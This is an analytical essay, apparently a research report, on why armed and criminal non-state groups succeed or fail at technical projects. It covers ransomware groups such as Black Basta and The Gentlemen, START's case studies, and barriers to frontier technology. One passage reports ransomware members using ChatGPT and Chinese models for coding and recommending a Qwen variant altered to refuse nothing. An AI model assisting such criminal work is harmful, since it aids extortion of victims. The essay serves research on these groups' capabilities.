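Black Basta appeared in April 2022, two months after the Conti leak. Trellix's *Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks* treats it as Conti under a new name, and its leader had been a Conti manager known as Tramp. The group named about 580 victims before it stopped in January 2025 (Yoshikawa, Kasuya et al., *Behind Black Basta*, 2025).

People came and went quickly. Of the 49 listed accounts, 21 were active for at least 250 days, but 22 lasted less than 100 days, and seven of those less than ten. One programmer seems to have used three of the accounts, so there were probably slightly fewer people than accounts. Different members negotiated ransoms, phoned people, ran servers and published stolen data. The leader was involved in nearly everything and wrote about 40% of the messages.

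According to Trellix, this group had two offices in Moscow, where it spent about $2,000 a week on food. Members ate and slept there, and most messages were sent between 8 a.m. and 7 p.m. on weekdays. Yoshikawa and colleagues think the leader kept people together to prevent leaks and keep the attacks going. Working side by side would also have helped members pass on tacit knowledge.

### Why specialisation raised output

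Ransomware groups can buy much of what they need from other criminals. Access brokers, for example, break into companies' networks and sell the access. The Center for Internet Security's *The Conti Leaks* explains that this saves affiliates time and lets them attack more victims. Suppose a crew needs six weeks for each victim and spends four of them getting in. If it buys access instead, each victim takes two weeks, so it can attack three times as many in a year.

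Affiliates also spread the cost of the software. If a group spends F a year on developing and maintaining its ransomware, and each of n attacks has other costs of v, the average cost of an attack is

F/n + v

If F is $1 million, the software adds $100,000 to the cost of each attack at ten attacks a year, but only $2,000 at 500. Affiliates let a group reach 500 without hiring the many extra people it would need to do all the break-ins itself.

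LockBit, which began in 2019, took this model furthest. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) quotes the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which found that LockBit claimed more victims in 2022 than any other ransomware group. CISA also noted that LockBit's many affiliates were unconnected to each other and worked in very different ways.

The operators' share of ransoms seems to have fallen over time. Gray and colleagues found that the most common share was 35% for Ryuk, Conti's predecessor, and 20% for Conti. The Gentlemen, a group that emerged in 2025, asks for only 10%. These figures come from a few payments and one group's advertisements, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that ransomware has become easy to obtain, and that groups now compete for people who can break into networks.

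Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) reports nine accounts in the group's leaked chats and about 332 published victims in the first months of 2026, or more than 60 a month, compared with about 18 for Black Basta. The nine accounts do not include every affiliate. Published victims usually have not paid, so the Gentlemen may not have earned more than Black Basta. Still, a small core can now support many attacks. The Gentlemen's administrator built the software, chose targets, handled payouts and carried out some attacks himself, so labour was less divided than in Conti. The group needed few people because much of what it used was available from outside.

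### How much they invented

Ransomware groups develop some software themselves. Black Basta spent two years on a program called Breaker, which was meant to replace the commercial and public tools it used to control victims' computers. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of LockBit's software and found that they shared more than 25 catalogued techniques. The later version was better at avoiding detection and had more encryption options, but the encryption methods were public standards. Traffickers improved their low-profile vessels in the same gradual way.

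The groups rented much of the rest or got it for free. Black Basta paid about $4,000 a month for one malicious program. The developer of another had 28 subscribers and asked for $1 million for a year's exclusive use, but the group rented it for a few months instead. CISA found LockBit affiliates using free and open-source tools intended for lawful work, and the Gentlemen's collection is also mostly publicly available tools.

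Yoshikawa and colleagues list only one Black Basta account with vulnerability research as its role. It was active for 12 days and sent 28 messages. Other members also looked for flaws, but in the chats they were often looking for ones that outsiders had already found. The leader considered sellers' offers of secret flaws, and another time shared code he had found on a public forum for a known flaw.

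The groups' most successful inventions were business methods, such as public sites for shaming victims who refused to pay. The first appeared in 2019, and about 80 groups had set one up by the time Gray and colleagues wrote. Leaks also spread methods between groups. KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026) describes members of the Gentlemen studying Black Basta's leaked chats as a practical guide.

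Anyone can copy a finished program, but a ransomware group that has to write a new one depends on the programmers it can find, and skilled ones are hard to replace. After police took down Qakbot, a malicious program that Black Basta relied on, the group needed about a year to develop a successor. Its leader said the new programmer was not as good as Qakbot's.

### What they do with AI

Black Basta's members used ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 for work that a lawful company might also give an assistant. They bought accounts on an online marketplace and used them to write formal letters in English, fix bugs and translate code between programming languages.

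The Gentlemen's chats show members using AI for larger pieces of work. The administrator said he built the group's management panel in three days with AI, but warned that the user still has to understand and correct the code. Members preferred Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, and also used them to look up technical details. One recommended a version of Qwen, an open-weight model, altered so that it would not refuse any request.

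Another member proposed renting processing power and using a model to search hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. He admitted he had no idea how to do it but thought it was possible. Check Point Research found no sign that the group had carried out the idea.

AI saved Black Basta and the Gentlemen time on ordinary programming and writing, but neither group's chats show it finding a new kind of attack. Black Basta's chats end in 2024 and the Gentlemen's in April 2026, so they can't show how criminals use more recent models. Google's security researchers expected AI to help both attackers and defenders find security flaws faster in 2026.

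### Unknown flaws and state hackers

A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers exploit before the maker has released a fix. Finding one usually takes more skill than using a flaw that somebody has already described, so zero-days are a reasonable measure of how close criminals are to the frontier. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, give Google's counts of zero-days that attackers are known to have used:

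| Zero-days used by | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals seeking money | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Chinese state espionage groups | 12 | 5 | At least 10 |
| Everyone, including unidentified attackers | 100 | 78 | 90 |

On these figures, criminals are not far behind the most active state. Security Boulevard's *Spyware Makers Topped Google's List of Zero-Day Exploits for the First Time* reports that Google attributed 12 of the 2025 zero-days to state-sponsored groups in total and 15 to commercial spyware companies and their customers. The percentages it quotes imply that Google could identify who used the exploit in only about 43 of the 90 cases. State hackers probably hide better than criminals, who have to contact their victims to get paid, so the true gap is likely wider.

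A group that uses a zero-day may not have discovered it. In July 2025 a Russian criminal group that overlaps with Evil Corp used a zero-day to get into victims' systems, the first time Google had seen it do so. Other attackers were using the same flaw in the same period. They seem more likely to have bought it from the same seller than to have each found it independently.

Only two of the nine zero-days that criminals used in 2025 led to ransomware. A few criminals use zero-days regularly, and Google links one group, FIN11, to them in four of the previous five years. In 2025 attackers who claimed a connection with Cl0p, an extortion brand that FIN11 has used, exploited a flaw in Oracle's business software weeks before a fix was available. They then sent extortion emails to executives at many organisations, which shows that a single unknown flaw can produce many victims.

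Most ransomware groups have little reason to invest in zero-days. A spy who wants one ministry's files has to get past that ministry's defences, but an extortionist can attack any company that has money and has not fixed a known flaw. The small number of zero-days in ransomware attacks therefore reflects the groups' needs as well as their abilities, so it is not good evidence that they could never find more.

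### Shelter in Russia

Members of a ransomware group need somewhere safe to live, even though their servers can be almost anywhere. Russia has given some of them a degree of safety by leaving them alone. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, argues that the Russian government protects ransomware networks that are useful to the state and sacrifices criminals it regards as expendable.

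Black Basta's leader said in a private message in November 2022 that he had been paying people in two Russian intelligence services for a long time. LeMagIT published the message, and DataBreaches' *Black Basta exposed* (2025) quotes it. In June 2024, Armenian police arrested a Russian man whom German police later named as the group's alleged leader. The leader's chat account fell silent at the same time. When he returned in July, he said that Russian officials had flown in to get him out.

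Computer Weekly instead reports that the Armenian court had to release him because it missed its 72-hour deadline. The judge was later disciplined. Both accounts could be true if somebody arranged the delay, but the leader also had an obvious reason to make his colleagues think he was untouchable.

The protection had limits. In March 2024 another member warned the leader that the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, was looking for him because Black Basta appeared to have attacked a "friendly" country. The leader insisted that the group never locked anyone's files in such countries. The protection also did not extend to members abroad. CyberScoop reported that police in Ukraine later raided the homes of two Russians accused of working for the group.

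A state benefits differently from sheltering a ransomware group than from arming an insurgency. Russia did not have to supply Black Basta with software or money, and it could deny any connection. The group got a place where it could rent offices and keep a team together for years.

### What broke groups up

A large staff has to discuss its work in order to divide it, so Conti's chats contained a lot of information, and one person with access could leak all of it. Black Basta's members later recalled that sanctions had also hurt Conti by stopping victims from paying, because a payment would have counted as support for an enemy country.

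Black Basta was in trouble well before its own chats leaked in February 2025. In May 2024 it attacked Ascension, an American hospital network, but an error left the files improperly encrypted. Members feared sanctions and American retaliation against their servers, and the leader told them to suggest new names for the group. Communications of the ACM quotes an intelligence officer at the security company PRODAFT, who says quarrels over money had made the group unstable. Its last known attacks were in January 2025, so the leak can't have stopped them.

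Police did more visible damage to LockBit. In February 2024, agencies from 12 countries seized its servers in Operation Cronos, and Castaño and colleagues cite an estimate that its revenue fell by almost 80%. The group kept operating, and at least seven earlier members seem to have returned. It also became much less selective, letting almost anyone join a new low-level affiliate scheme for $777. Of the 75 users in the leaked database, 62 were labelled "newbie". The group stored its passwords unencrypted, and some were as easy to guess as the group's name followed by three digits.

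Members of a group that has been broken up often regroup quickly. People from Dyre, a criminal operation that police closed in 2015, moved on to Trickbot, which then worked closely with Ryuk and Conti. Ryuk largely wound down in March 2020 just as Conti emerged, and Black Basta followed Conti within months. A group can set up a new name and chat server quickly, but it needs longer to replace a good programmer, as Black Basta found with Qakbot, or to repair its reputation, as LockBit found with its affiliates.

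Other groups also take over the business. KELA counted 3,349 publicly claimed victims worldwide between January and mid-May 2026, about 14.5% more than in the same period of 2025. The Gentlemen, a group less than a year old, claimed 10% of them.

Ransomware groups' total income has not kept pace with the number of attacks they claim. Chainalysis put ransom payments at more than $600 million in 2021 and $892 million in 2024. For 2025 it had traced about $820 million and expected the total to reach $900 million, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Claimed attacks rose by 50% that year, so average income per claimed attack fell by about a third. The share of victims who paid was 28%, the lowest on record. Groups mostly publish the names of victims who refuse to pay, so some of the rise in claimed attacks may reflect more refusals.

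## What separated success from failure

Ransomware groups with a few dozen members have run profitable businesses for years, while Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than $1 billion, never made a biological weapon that harmed anyone. This may be partly because some groups are more patient or better organised than others, and partly because writing malicious software is far easier than making a biological weapon.

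### What START found in six cases

For a special issue on complex engineering efforts, START's researchers studied the IRA's mortars, Aum Shinrikyo's chemical and nuclear programmes, the FARC's submarines, Los Zetas' radio network, Hamas's tunnels and the A. Q. Khan network. Hardly anyone had compared such projects systematically, so Ackerman's introduction gave the researchers a common set of questions. Ackerman then compared why each group began, how it did the work and what decided the outcome.

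According to START, a group is most likely to begin a project like this when its situation has changed, its existing tools are inadequate, and it cannot get the technology it needs from anyone else. START says this was arguably a key driver for the IRA, the FARC and Los Zetas, three of the six cases.

Some cases outside the study also fit. Islamic State gradually stopped building whole drones when it could buy better ones. The Houthis began assembling missiles locally as complete ones became harder to deliver, and Black Basta developed a successor to Qakbot after police took Qakbot down. Aum Shinrikyo fits less well. Nobody would sell the cult the weapons it wanted, but it wanted them because of Asahara's prophecies, not because its existing tools had stopped working.

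START also lists five features of the groups most likely to attempt such projects and succeed. They like taking risks, can commit substantial resources for a long time, and have a specialised unit that works somewhere relatively secure. They also persevere after setbacks, and have the necessary expertise or can get it fairly easily.

These are hypotheses, and START says they need further research. The academic index Scopus lists only seven citations of Ackerman's comparative article, so few people seem to have tested them. The list also doesn't separate the factors that lead a group to attempt a project from those that help it succeed. A taste for risk, for example, probably affects whether a group starts a project more than whether its device works.

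### Los Zetas' radio network

Los Zetas began as the armed wing of the Gulf Cartel, a Mexican trafficking organisation, and many of the first members had deserted from the army or police. Halverson dates their encrypted radio network to 2006–2011, when it expanded to stretch from Texas to Guatemala. Lookouts used it to warn of approaching soldiers, and commanders used it to follow drug shipments across the country.

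Popular Science's *Radio Tecnico* identifies Jose Luis Del Toro Estrada, who owned a small radio shop in McAllen, Texas, as the man who built the cartel's network. His team of specialists programmed the equipment and researched new technology. The cartel probably spent tens of millions of dollars on the network, but nearly all of the equipment was off the shelf. The achievement may have been less unusual than it first appeared, because a Mexican military official disputed the American account of a single network, and other Mexican groups ran similar ones.

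American agents arrested Del Toro Estrada in September 2008, and he later cooperated with them. The network lasted about three years after his arrest. In one operation in 2011, Mexican forces seized 167 antennas and nearly 3,000 radios and phones, but the cartel put up new antennas when the troops left. At least 36 technicians and engineers disappeared in Mexico from 2009 onwards, and Popular Science suggests that the Zetas may have forced some of them to maintain the network.

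### Hamas's tunnels

The Israeli army said it had destroyed more than 30 tunnels into Israel by the end of its Gaza campaign in August 2014, according to *Digging Into Israel* (Watkins and James, 2016). START's *Intern team authors peer-reviewed journal article on Hamas* says Watkins and James concluded that the tunnels had only limited success as a way of attacking the Israeli army, but frightened people and proved that Hamas could carry out complex engineering.

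The much larger network inside Gaza mattered more in the war that began in October 2023. In 2021, Hamas claimed to have more than 500 kilometres of tunnels, according to Reuters' *Inside the tunnels of Gaza*. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, puts the total at about 560 to 720 kilometres (350 to 450 miles). *Subterranean Operations*, a US Army paper (Andrews, 2025), reports some 5,700 shafts and says the network was more extensive than the Israelis had thought.

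Captured documents and Israeli investigations indicate that a kilometre of standard Hamas tunnel took a year to dig and cost $275,000. At that price, the whole network would have cost $155 million to $200 million. Some analysts estimate that it cost over $1 billion, because the larger tunnels were far more expensive. If each crew dug a kilometre a year, Hamas would have needed around 40 crews digging at once for fifteen years. So Hamas was able to build such a large network mainly because it was patient and its crews kept repeating a job they already knew.

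Hamas also learned from being bombed. In 2021 Israel believed it had destroyed sixty miles of tunnel, and Hamas's leaders then approved $225,000 for extra doors to limit the damage from future strikes. In January 2026, after more than two years of war, Israeli operations had reached only about half of the network, according to Israeli assessments reported by the Israeli news site Walla and cited in *Israeli Assessments Reveal Limited Success in Destroying Gaza Tunnels* (Days of Palestine, 2026). A month later, *Beneath Gaza, Israel's war with Hamas has only begun* (Levi, 2026) still described the tunnels as a threat. Hamas and the Israeli army both have reasons to present the tunnels as formidable, but they roughly agree on the network's size.

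### A count of 46 kinds of adaptation

*Understanding and Reducing the Ability of Violent Nonstate Actors to Adapt to Change*, a RAND study for the US Army by Vasseur, Serena and colleagues, counted the changes groups made rather than examining their individual projects. It divided the histories of 15 groups, including the FARC, the IRA, the Tamil Tigers and Hamas, into 106 periods of roughly five years. For each period, it recorded which of 46 kinds of adaptation the group had made, such as finding a new ally, source of money or weapon.

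All 15 groups adopted new military equipment or technology at some point, and they did so in 60 of the 99 periods with any recorded adaptations. Thirteen also found a novel use for equipment. Vasseur and colleagues expect both kinds of change whatever strategy a government follows.

The average group made five adaptations while it was forming, 15 in the next period, and between 15 and 19 in each later period. The rate jumped early, but these averages don't support the study's headline finding that most adaptations occur in a group's first five years. A group that kept up this pace for 25 years would make only about a fifth of its adaptations in the first five.

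Frequent adaptation is a poor sign of technical ability. Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, averaged 31 adaptations per period and the FARC about 9.5, yet the FARC lasted 55 years and is one of START's examples of impressive engineering. The researchers counted adaptations without judging whether they helped.

### Grading the cases

The table grades the main cases on difficulty and feedback. Difficulty covers only the work the group did itself. It is low if ordinary customers or briefly trained soldiers can do the same work, medium if the work resembles that of tradespeople, programmers or factory workers, and high if it has mostly required governments or specialised industries. The grade depends on who else can do the task, so a task isn't rated as hard merely because the group failed. Feedback is good if the group quickly found out whether its device worked and acted on the result.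 The table excludes the Khan network because Khan ran a government laboratory.

| Project | Difficulty | Route | Safe territory | Expertise | Feedback | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided missiles (Afghan mujahideen, Hezbollah) | Low | Gift | Yes | From sponsors | Good | Worked |
| Armed quadcopters (Islamic State) | Low | Adapting civilian goods | Yes, until 2017 | Enough | Good | Worked for months |
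| Roadside bombs (Iraq, Afghanistan) | Low | Adapting civilian goods | Partly | Widespread | Good | Worked |
| Light aircraft (Tamil Tigers) | Low | Purchase | Yes | A few pilots | Little | Little damage |
| Radio network (Los Zetas) | Medium | Adapting civilian goods | Partly | Hired, perhaps kidnapped | Good | Worked |
| Tunnels (Hamas) | Medium | Own development | Yes | Built up over years | Good | Worked, mainly in defence |
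| Low-profile vessels (traffickers) | Medium | Own development | Partly | Local boatbuilders | Good | Worked |
| Attack boats (Tamil Tigers) | Medium | Own hulls, bought engines | Yes | Engineering graduates | Good | Worked |
| Mortars (IRA) | Medium | Own development | Partly | Standing team | Good | Worked, inaccurately |
| Ransomware | Medium | Own development, rented tools | Yes, in Russia | Easy to hire | Good | Worked |
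| Ballistic missiles (Houthis) | Medium | Gift of designs and parts | Yes | Foreign instructors | Good | Worked |
| Fully submersible vessels (traffickers) | High | Own development | Partly | Some engineers | Little | No confirmed success |
| Sarin (Aum Shinrikyo) | High | Own development | Yes | Trained chemists | Some | About 20 deaths, far below its aims |
| Biological weapons (Aum Shinrikyo) | High | Own development | Yes | Wrong speciality | Ignored | Failed |
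| Nuclear weapons (Aum Shinrikyo) | High | Own development | Yes | Almost none | None | Failed |

These grades are judgements made knowing how each case ended, which probably makes the pattern look neater than it was. The Houthis' grade is the most debatable, since their part of the work rates as medium only because Iran supplied the motors and guidance.

Ten of the 11 easier projects succeeded, and none of the four hard ones fully did. If the ten successes were distributed at random among the 15 projects, the chance that all ten would be easier projects is about 1 in 273. But Aum Shinrikyo ran three of the four hard projects, so the difference could partly reflect the cult's poor management rather than the projects' difficulty.

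Safe territory was much less closely linked to success. Six of the ten projects with safe territory succeeded, as did four of the five with only partly safe territory. Every group had at least some, so the table doesn't show how a project would fare with none. Islamic State's drone campaign faded as the group lost its cities, which suggests that safe territory matters at least as much for keeping a technology as for getting it.

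### Testing the five features

START drew its five features from its own cases, so cases it did not study are a fairer test. Iraq's roadside bombs fit the list poorly. They killed a great many people, though most of the many groups that used them are very unlikely to have had a specialised unit with long-term resources. The Gentlemen also fit poorly, since they ran a leading ransomware operation with a very small core. The Sea Tigers and the Houthis fit better, since both had money, workshops and territory for years. The features seem to matter less when a task is easy or when others sell most of what it requires.

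Aum Shinrikyo is the obvious test case for a hard task. The cult took risks, had plenty of money, and ran its own weapons plants with little police interference, so it appeared to have at least three of the five features.

Whether the cult had the other two, perseverance and expertise, depends on how they are defined. It stuck to its goal but kept abandoning its methods. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult, but also describes short attention spans and little patience with technical problems, both in its arms buying and in its later biological work. The IRA persevered more usefully, developing 17 models of mortar over 24 years. The cult had expertise in the sense that it had scientists, but its leading biologist had the wrong speciality.

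The five features would be more informative if they were defined more narrowly. Persistence would mean continuing to improve one design, and expertise would mean experience of the particular task. Security would have to include the group's belief that it is safe, because Aum Shinrikyo dismantled its laboratories over a mistaken fear of a raid. Under these definitions, the cult's biological programme would have only two of the five features, appetite for risk and money. But changing a definition after seeing the result can make almost any theory fit, so the narrower versions need testing on other cases.

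Feedback separates the successes from the failures in the table as well as difficulty does, though it is not on START's list. All ten successful projects had good feedback and the other five did not. Traffickers knew whether a boat had arrived, and a ransomware group soon knows whether a victim's files are locked. Aum Shinrikyo's scientists got clear results from their tests on mice but ignored them. Feedback and difficulty are hard to separate, though, because a group can test a fibreglass boat in an afternoon but can hardly test a nuclear weapon at all.

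### Comparing projects within one group

When the same group attempts two projects, its leader, money and pursuers stay roughly the same, so a difference in results is more likely to come from the tasks. Aum Shinrikyo killed people with sarin, but its attacks with bacteria harmed nobody. Colombian traffickers moved hundreds of tonnes of cocaine in low-profile vessels but have no confirmed success with a fully submersible one. Islamic State bombed its enemies with shop-bought quadcopters, but used the fixed-wing drones it built itself mostly for scouting. The Tamil Tigers' attack boats sank warships, but their small submarines never entered service.

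In all four groups, the easier project did better. Factors other than difficulty may also have affected the results, since the cult's chemists were better suited to their work than its biologists, and different traffickers may have built the two kinds of vessel. Still, such factors are unlikely to have favoured the easier project every time.

Success at the same task varies with who attempts it. IRA brigades with more technical expertise hit their intended targets more often. Bleek counts only two known non-state attempts to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon: Aum Shinrikyo's, which failed despite the group's wealth, and the letters sent to American politicians and media offices in 2001, which killed five people. The FBI blamed the letters on a scientist who had worked with anthrax for years at a US Army laboratory and who died before any trial. If the FBI was right,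 the successful attempt was the work of one experienced specialist with access to a state's laboratory.

### How much the task explains

An alternative to START's account is that the difficulty of the technology explains most of the pattern, and that groups look capable when they choose something easy. State programmes support this, since even South Africa's and Iraq's biological weapons were poor. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues put more weight on a group's ability to learn as an organisation, which they argue drives its adoption of new technology. But their own history of drone use supports the difficulty explanation, since armed groups that had failed with drones for twenty years began to succeed when shops started selling good quadcopters.

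The two accounts are compatible. Designers of school tests use a formula, the Rasch model, for how pupils of different ability do on questions of different difficulty. If a is a group's ability and d the difficulty of its task, the chance of success is

1/(1 + e^(d − a))

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an ordinary group has an ability of 1 and a well-run group, with all of START's features, has an ability of 2.

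| Task | Ordinary group | Well-run group |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (d = −1) | 88% | 95% |
| Middling (d = 2) | 27% | 50% |
| Very hard (d = 5) | 2% | 5% |

Good organisation makes the most difference on tasks of moderate difficulty, since nearly all groups manage the easy ones and fail at the very hard ones. This would explain why START's features fit mortars, tunnels and radio networks better than roadside bombs or nuclear weapons.

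A task's difficulty probably explains most of why a project succeeds or fails, but groups are partly responsible for that difficulty, because they choose their tasks and can make them easier. The Houthis made a very hard problem manageable by getting designs, parts and teachers from Iran. Hamas chose a task that crews could repeat for fifteen years. Aum Shinrikyo's leader chose projects that were very hard or impossible.

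### Which way the evidence is biased

There are very few cases, especially of the most ambitious projects. Aum Shinrikyo was the first terrorist group to use chemical weapons successfully, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* (2018). One more well-documented case could change the conclusions a good deal, though the small number of cases does not bias them in a particular direction.

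Researchers also choose cases they can study. The START interns who studied the tunnels listed many groups, then narrowed the list by how much literature existed and how interesting each case might be. Vasseur and colleagues began with 135 groups and kept 15 that had lasted at least ten years and left plenty of sources. They warn against applying their results to new groups. Both methods favour large, long-lived organisations, which makes armed groups in general look more capable than they are.

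Evidence from captured equipment, by contrast, tends to understate what a group can do. Navies can examine only the smuggling vessels they catch, which may be worse than the ones that get through. A submarine that police seize half-built counts as a failure even if it would have worked. Seizures also rarely include the most important parts of the Houthis' missiles.

The direction of the bias depends partly on what the technology is for. Weapons that work get used and become publicly known, while failed ones may never be discovered. With smuggling methods, the failures are more visible because police find them, while the successes stay secret. Most projects in the table are weapons, so the table probably overstates how often such efforts succeed.

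Abandoned attempts are likely to be the largest gap in the record. *Choose Your Weapon* (Koehler-Derrick and Milton, 2017) cites historians who observe that modern terrorists rely almost exclusively on guns and bombs. Some of these terrorists may have tried something harder first. An article in Small Wars Journal describes attackers who find complex weapons too difficult or expensive and go back to guns and knives. Their attacks can then look like any others.

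Ten of the 15 projects in the table worked, or 67%, but an unknown number of projects are missing. The true success rate may be lower, because failures may be less likely to become known. Suppose groups make 40 serious attempts at a difficult technology and ten succeed. If outsiders learn of nine successes but only six of the 30 failures, they will see a success rate of 60% when the true rate is 25%.

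The missing failures also make START's features hard to test. A group that gives up after a month leaves no case study, so almost every group on record looks persistent, whether or not persistence helped. And if some groups had all five features but failed and never told anyone, the features look like better predictors of success than they are.

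## Why no non-state group has reached state-level high technology

As far as anyone knows, no hunted group has designed and produced a system at the frontier of its time without a state's help. Hidden failures can distort a comparison of mortars and tunnels, but a success on this scale, such as a cartel building its own fighter jet, would be hard to miss. Some apparent exceptions do not meet all of these conditions. The Afghan rebels did not design their Stinger missiles, the Houthis rely on Iran for their ballistic missiles, and A. Q. Khan's customers were governments. Aum Shinrikyo made its own sarin, but sarin was an old weapon by then.

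No non-state group has copied even the atomic bomb of 1945, so an explanation has to cover old state technology as well as new. Copying that bomb would not refute the claim, though, because it is no longer at the frontier.

### The closest cases

The most serious challenge to the claim is a submarine that Irish revolutionaries paid for in New York. John Philip Holland, an Irish schoolteacher living in New Jersey, offered the US Navy a design in 1875. The navy rejected it as "a fantastic scheme of a civilian landsman", according to a biography in *Favourite DIB lives* (Breen and McGee, 2020). Clan na Gael, an American organisation that wanted to end British rule in Ireland by force, then financed three boats, which had cost nearly $60,000 by 1883. The Paterson Museum (2025) values the $4,000 spent on the first boat at more than $100,000 today, which would put all three at over $1.5 million.

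Holland launched the second boat, which a reporter nicknamed the *Fenian Ram*, in 1881. It was 31 feet long and carried three people. American Heritage's *Holland Surfaces* says it stayed on the bottom for two and a half hours without harming the boat or crew, though Breen and McGee say bad riveting made it unseaworthy on long dives. Germany, Italy, Sweden, Russia and Turkey sent representatives to see it, and Britain sent spies, so their navies probably had nothing clearly better.

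The *Fenian Ram* was therefore close to the frontier, and no state had helped to build it. But the revolutionaries were working in the United States, while Britain was the state pursuing them. Holland could use a commercial ironworks in Manhattan, and the main official obstacle was harbour regulations.

The revolutionaries also never gained the skill they had paid for. In November 1883 one faction stole the boat but could not operate it and abandoned it. Holland continued his work without them, and in April 1900 the US Navy bought a later model for $150,000 as its first submarine.

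Chemical weapons are a weaker challenge to the claim that no non-state group has reached state-level high technology. According to Leitenberg's *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (2018), Islamic State made mustard gas in 2015, the first such success by a non-state group since Aum Shinrikyo made sarin about 22 years earlier. The gas was of poor quality. One French recruit seems to have been responsible for the work, and control of Mosul gave the group money and space. Armies had used mustard gas in 1917, almost a century earlier.

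Criminal hackers come closer to state-level technology. A criminal who discovers a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to its maker, may briefly have something that no state has. If FIN11 found its own zero-days, it did frontier work while police were hunting it. The claim that no non-state group has reached state-level high technology still holds, but only because it is about whole systems rather than single flaws.

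No hunted group has succeeded, so researchers have no successes to compare with the failures. They have to test the explanations on states and companies that faced only some of a hunted group's handicaps.

### Money

The simplest explanation is that state-level technology costs more than any non-state group can pay. The figures below are rough, and some are totals while others are yearly incomes.

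| Programme or group | Amount |
|---|---|
| American atomic bomb project, 1940s | $2bn, or over $30bn today |
| South Africa's six nuclear weapons, by its government's account | A few hundred million dollars |
| Chinese jet engines, over about ten years | More than $20bn |
| One factory for the most advanced chips | $20bn or more |
| Islamic State's income in 2014 | Perhaps $1bn–2bn |
| Aum Shinrikyo's assets | More than $1bn |
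| Tamil Tigers' yearly income, highest estimate | $200m–300m |
| Ransoms paid to Conti in 2021 | $180m |

Cost probably rules out jets and chips for non-state groups. At $300 million a year, the Tigers would have needed 67 years to spend what China spent on jet engines in ten. Cost is a much weaker explanation for nuclear weapons, because on paper Aum Shinrikyo could have afforded South Africa's programme. The South African figure probably leaves out much of what the state already had, such as trained physicists and a civilian nuclear industry, but a lack of money was not what stopped Aum.

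### Factories and supplies

Some technologies need plants that are too big to hide and too expensive to lose. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, although both governments had air defences. A hunted group would be even less able to protect such a plant. Hiding can still work, though. Iran kept its main enrichment plant out of public view until 2002, and Hamas dug hundreds of kilometres of tunnel under close surveillance. Islamic State did not need to hide its arms factories while it held Mosul.

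Governments can also control the supplies that advanced technology requires. The best evidence comes from China's attempt to make the machines that print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells these machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. A team that included former ASML engineers completed a Chinese prototype in early 2025. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated extreme ultraviolet light, but it produced no working chips, according to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah.

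TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’* says the project salvages parts from older machines and buys others through middlemen. The project is struggling to copy mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make. The official target for working chips is 2028, but 2030 is thought more realistic.

More recent reports describe some progress. A Chinese start-up has shown a 15-watt light source, while ASML's machines use ones of several hundred watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that the start-up's source is three to five years from mass production. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports that the prototype machine had still made no chips in August. In October, Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, still described China as far behind.

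A hunted group would face the same shortage of parts as China, but without its money, laboratories or protection from raids. Supply controls work best on goods with few makers and buyers. They did little to stop the Houthis from getting drone parts, which have many makers and buyers.

### Skill that organisations build up

China's project has experienced engineers as well as money, so missing parts may not be its only difficulty. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that modern weapons have become too complex to copy from plans. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any of them may interfere with another. With n components, the number of pairs is

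n(n − 1)/2

so 300 components make about 45,000 pairs and 300,000 make about 45 billion. Most pairs never affect each other, but the possible problems still multiply much faster than the parts.

The tolerances are also very small. Three screws standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. People learn to avoid such mistakes through years of work on earlier models, and much of what they know is tacit. U.S. shipyard workers take six to eight years to reach 90% of full productivity.

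Stealing the plans does not provide this experience. A spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet machine tools were not accurate enough to produce them. Andrea Gilli says in an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, that experience is also lost quickly when nobody is using it and takes a long time to regain.

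Japan's record supports the idea that copying has become harder. In 1905 its navy relied mostly on British-built warships, but within eight years Japan had commissioned battleships faster and larger than Britain's. In the 1980s and 1990s, with a far stronger economy and American help, it developed a fighter that was no better than the American model it was based on and cost at least twice as much.

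This also helps explain Holland's submarine. Gilli and Gilli note that in the 1900s and 1910s, self-taught people could still design and build aircraft engines in their own repair shops. In 1881, an inventor who hired an ironworks could plausibly build a submarine as good as any navy's, but a century later that was no longer possible.

The argument has held up less well for China. In 2019 Mauro Gilli said that China's most advanced jet engines still exploded in ground tests and that its engineers could not work out why. Within a few years China was flying its best fighter with Chinese engines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China has also begun to produce an older type of advanced chipmaking machine, although James puts output at five machines a year, against 130 for ASML. These advances suggest that a patient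 state can build up the skill in a few decades. They do not refute Gilli and Gilli, who said only that imitation had become much harder.

The evidence for this theory is also about states. A group doesn't have to train its own experts if it can hire people trained elsewhere, so the theory also has to explain why experts don't go to work for cartels.

### Secrecy and efficiency

Non-state groups may have fallen short partly because complicated work is hard to do in a hidden organisation. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro calls the underlying problem the terrorist's dilemma, in a book of that name. According to a review by Marone (2014), measures that protect a group from the police also make it less efficient with money and weaken its leaders' control over whom members attack.

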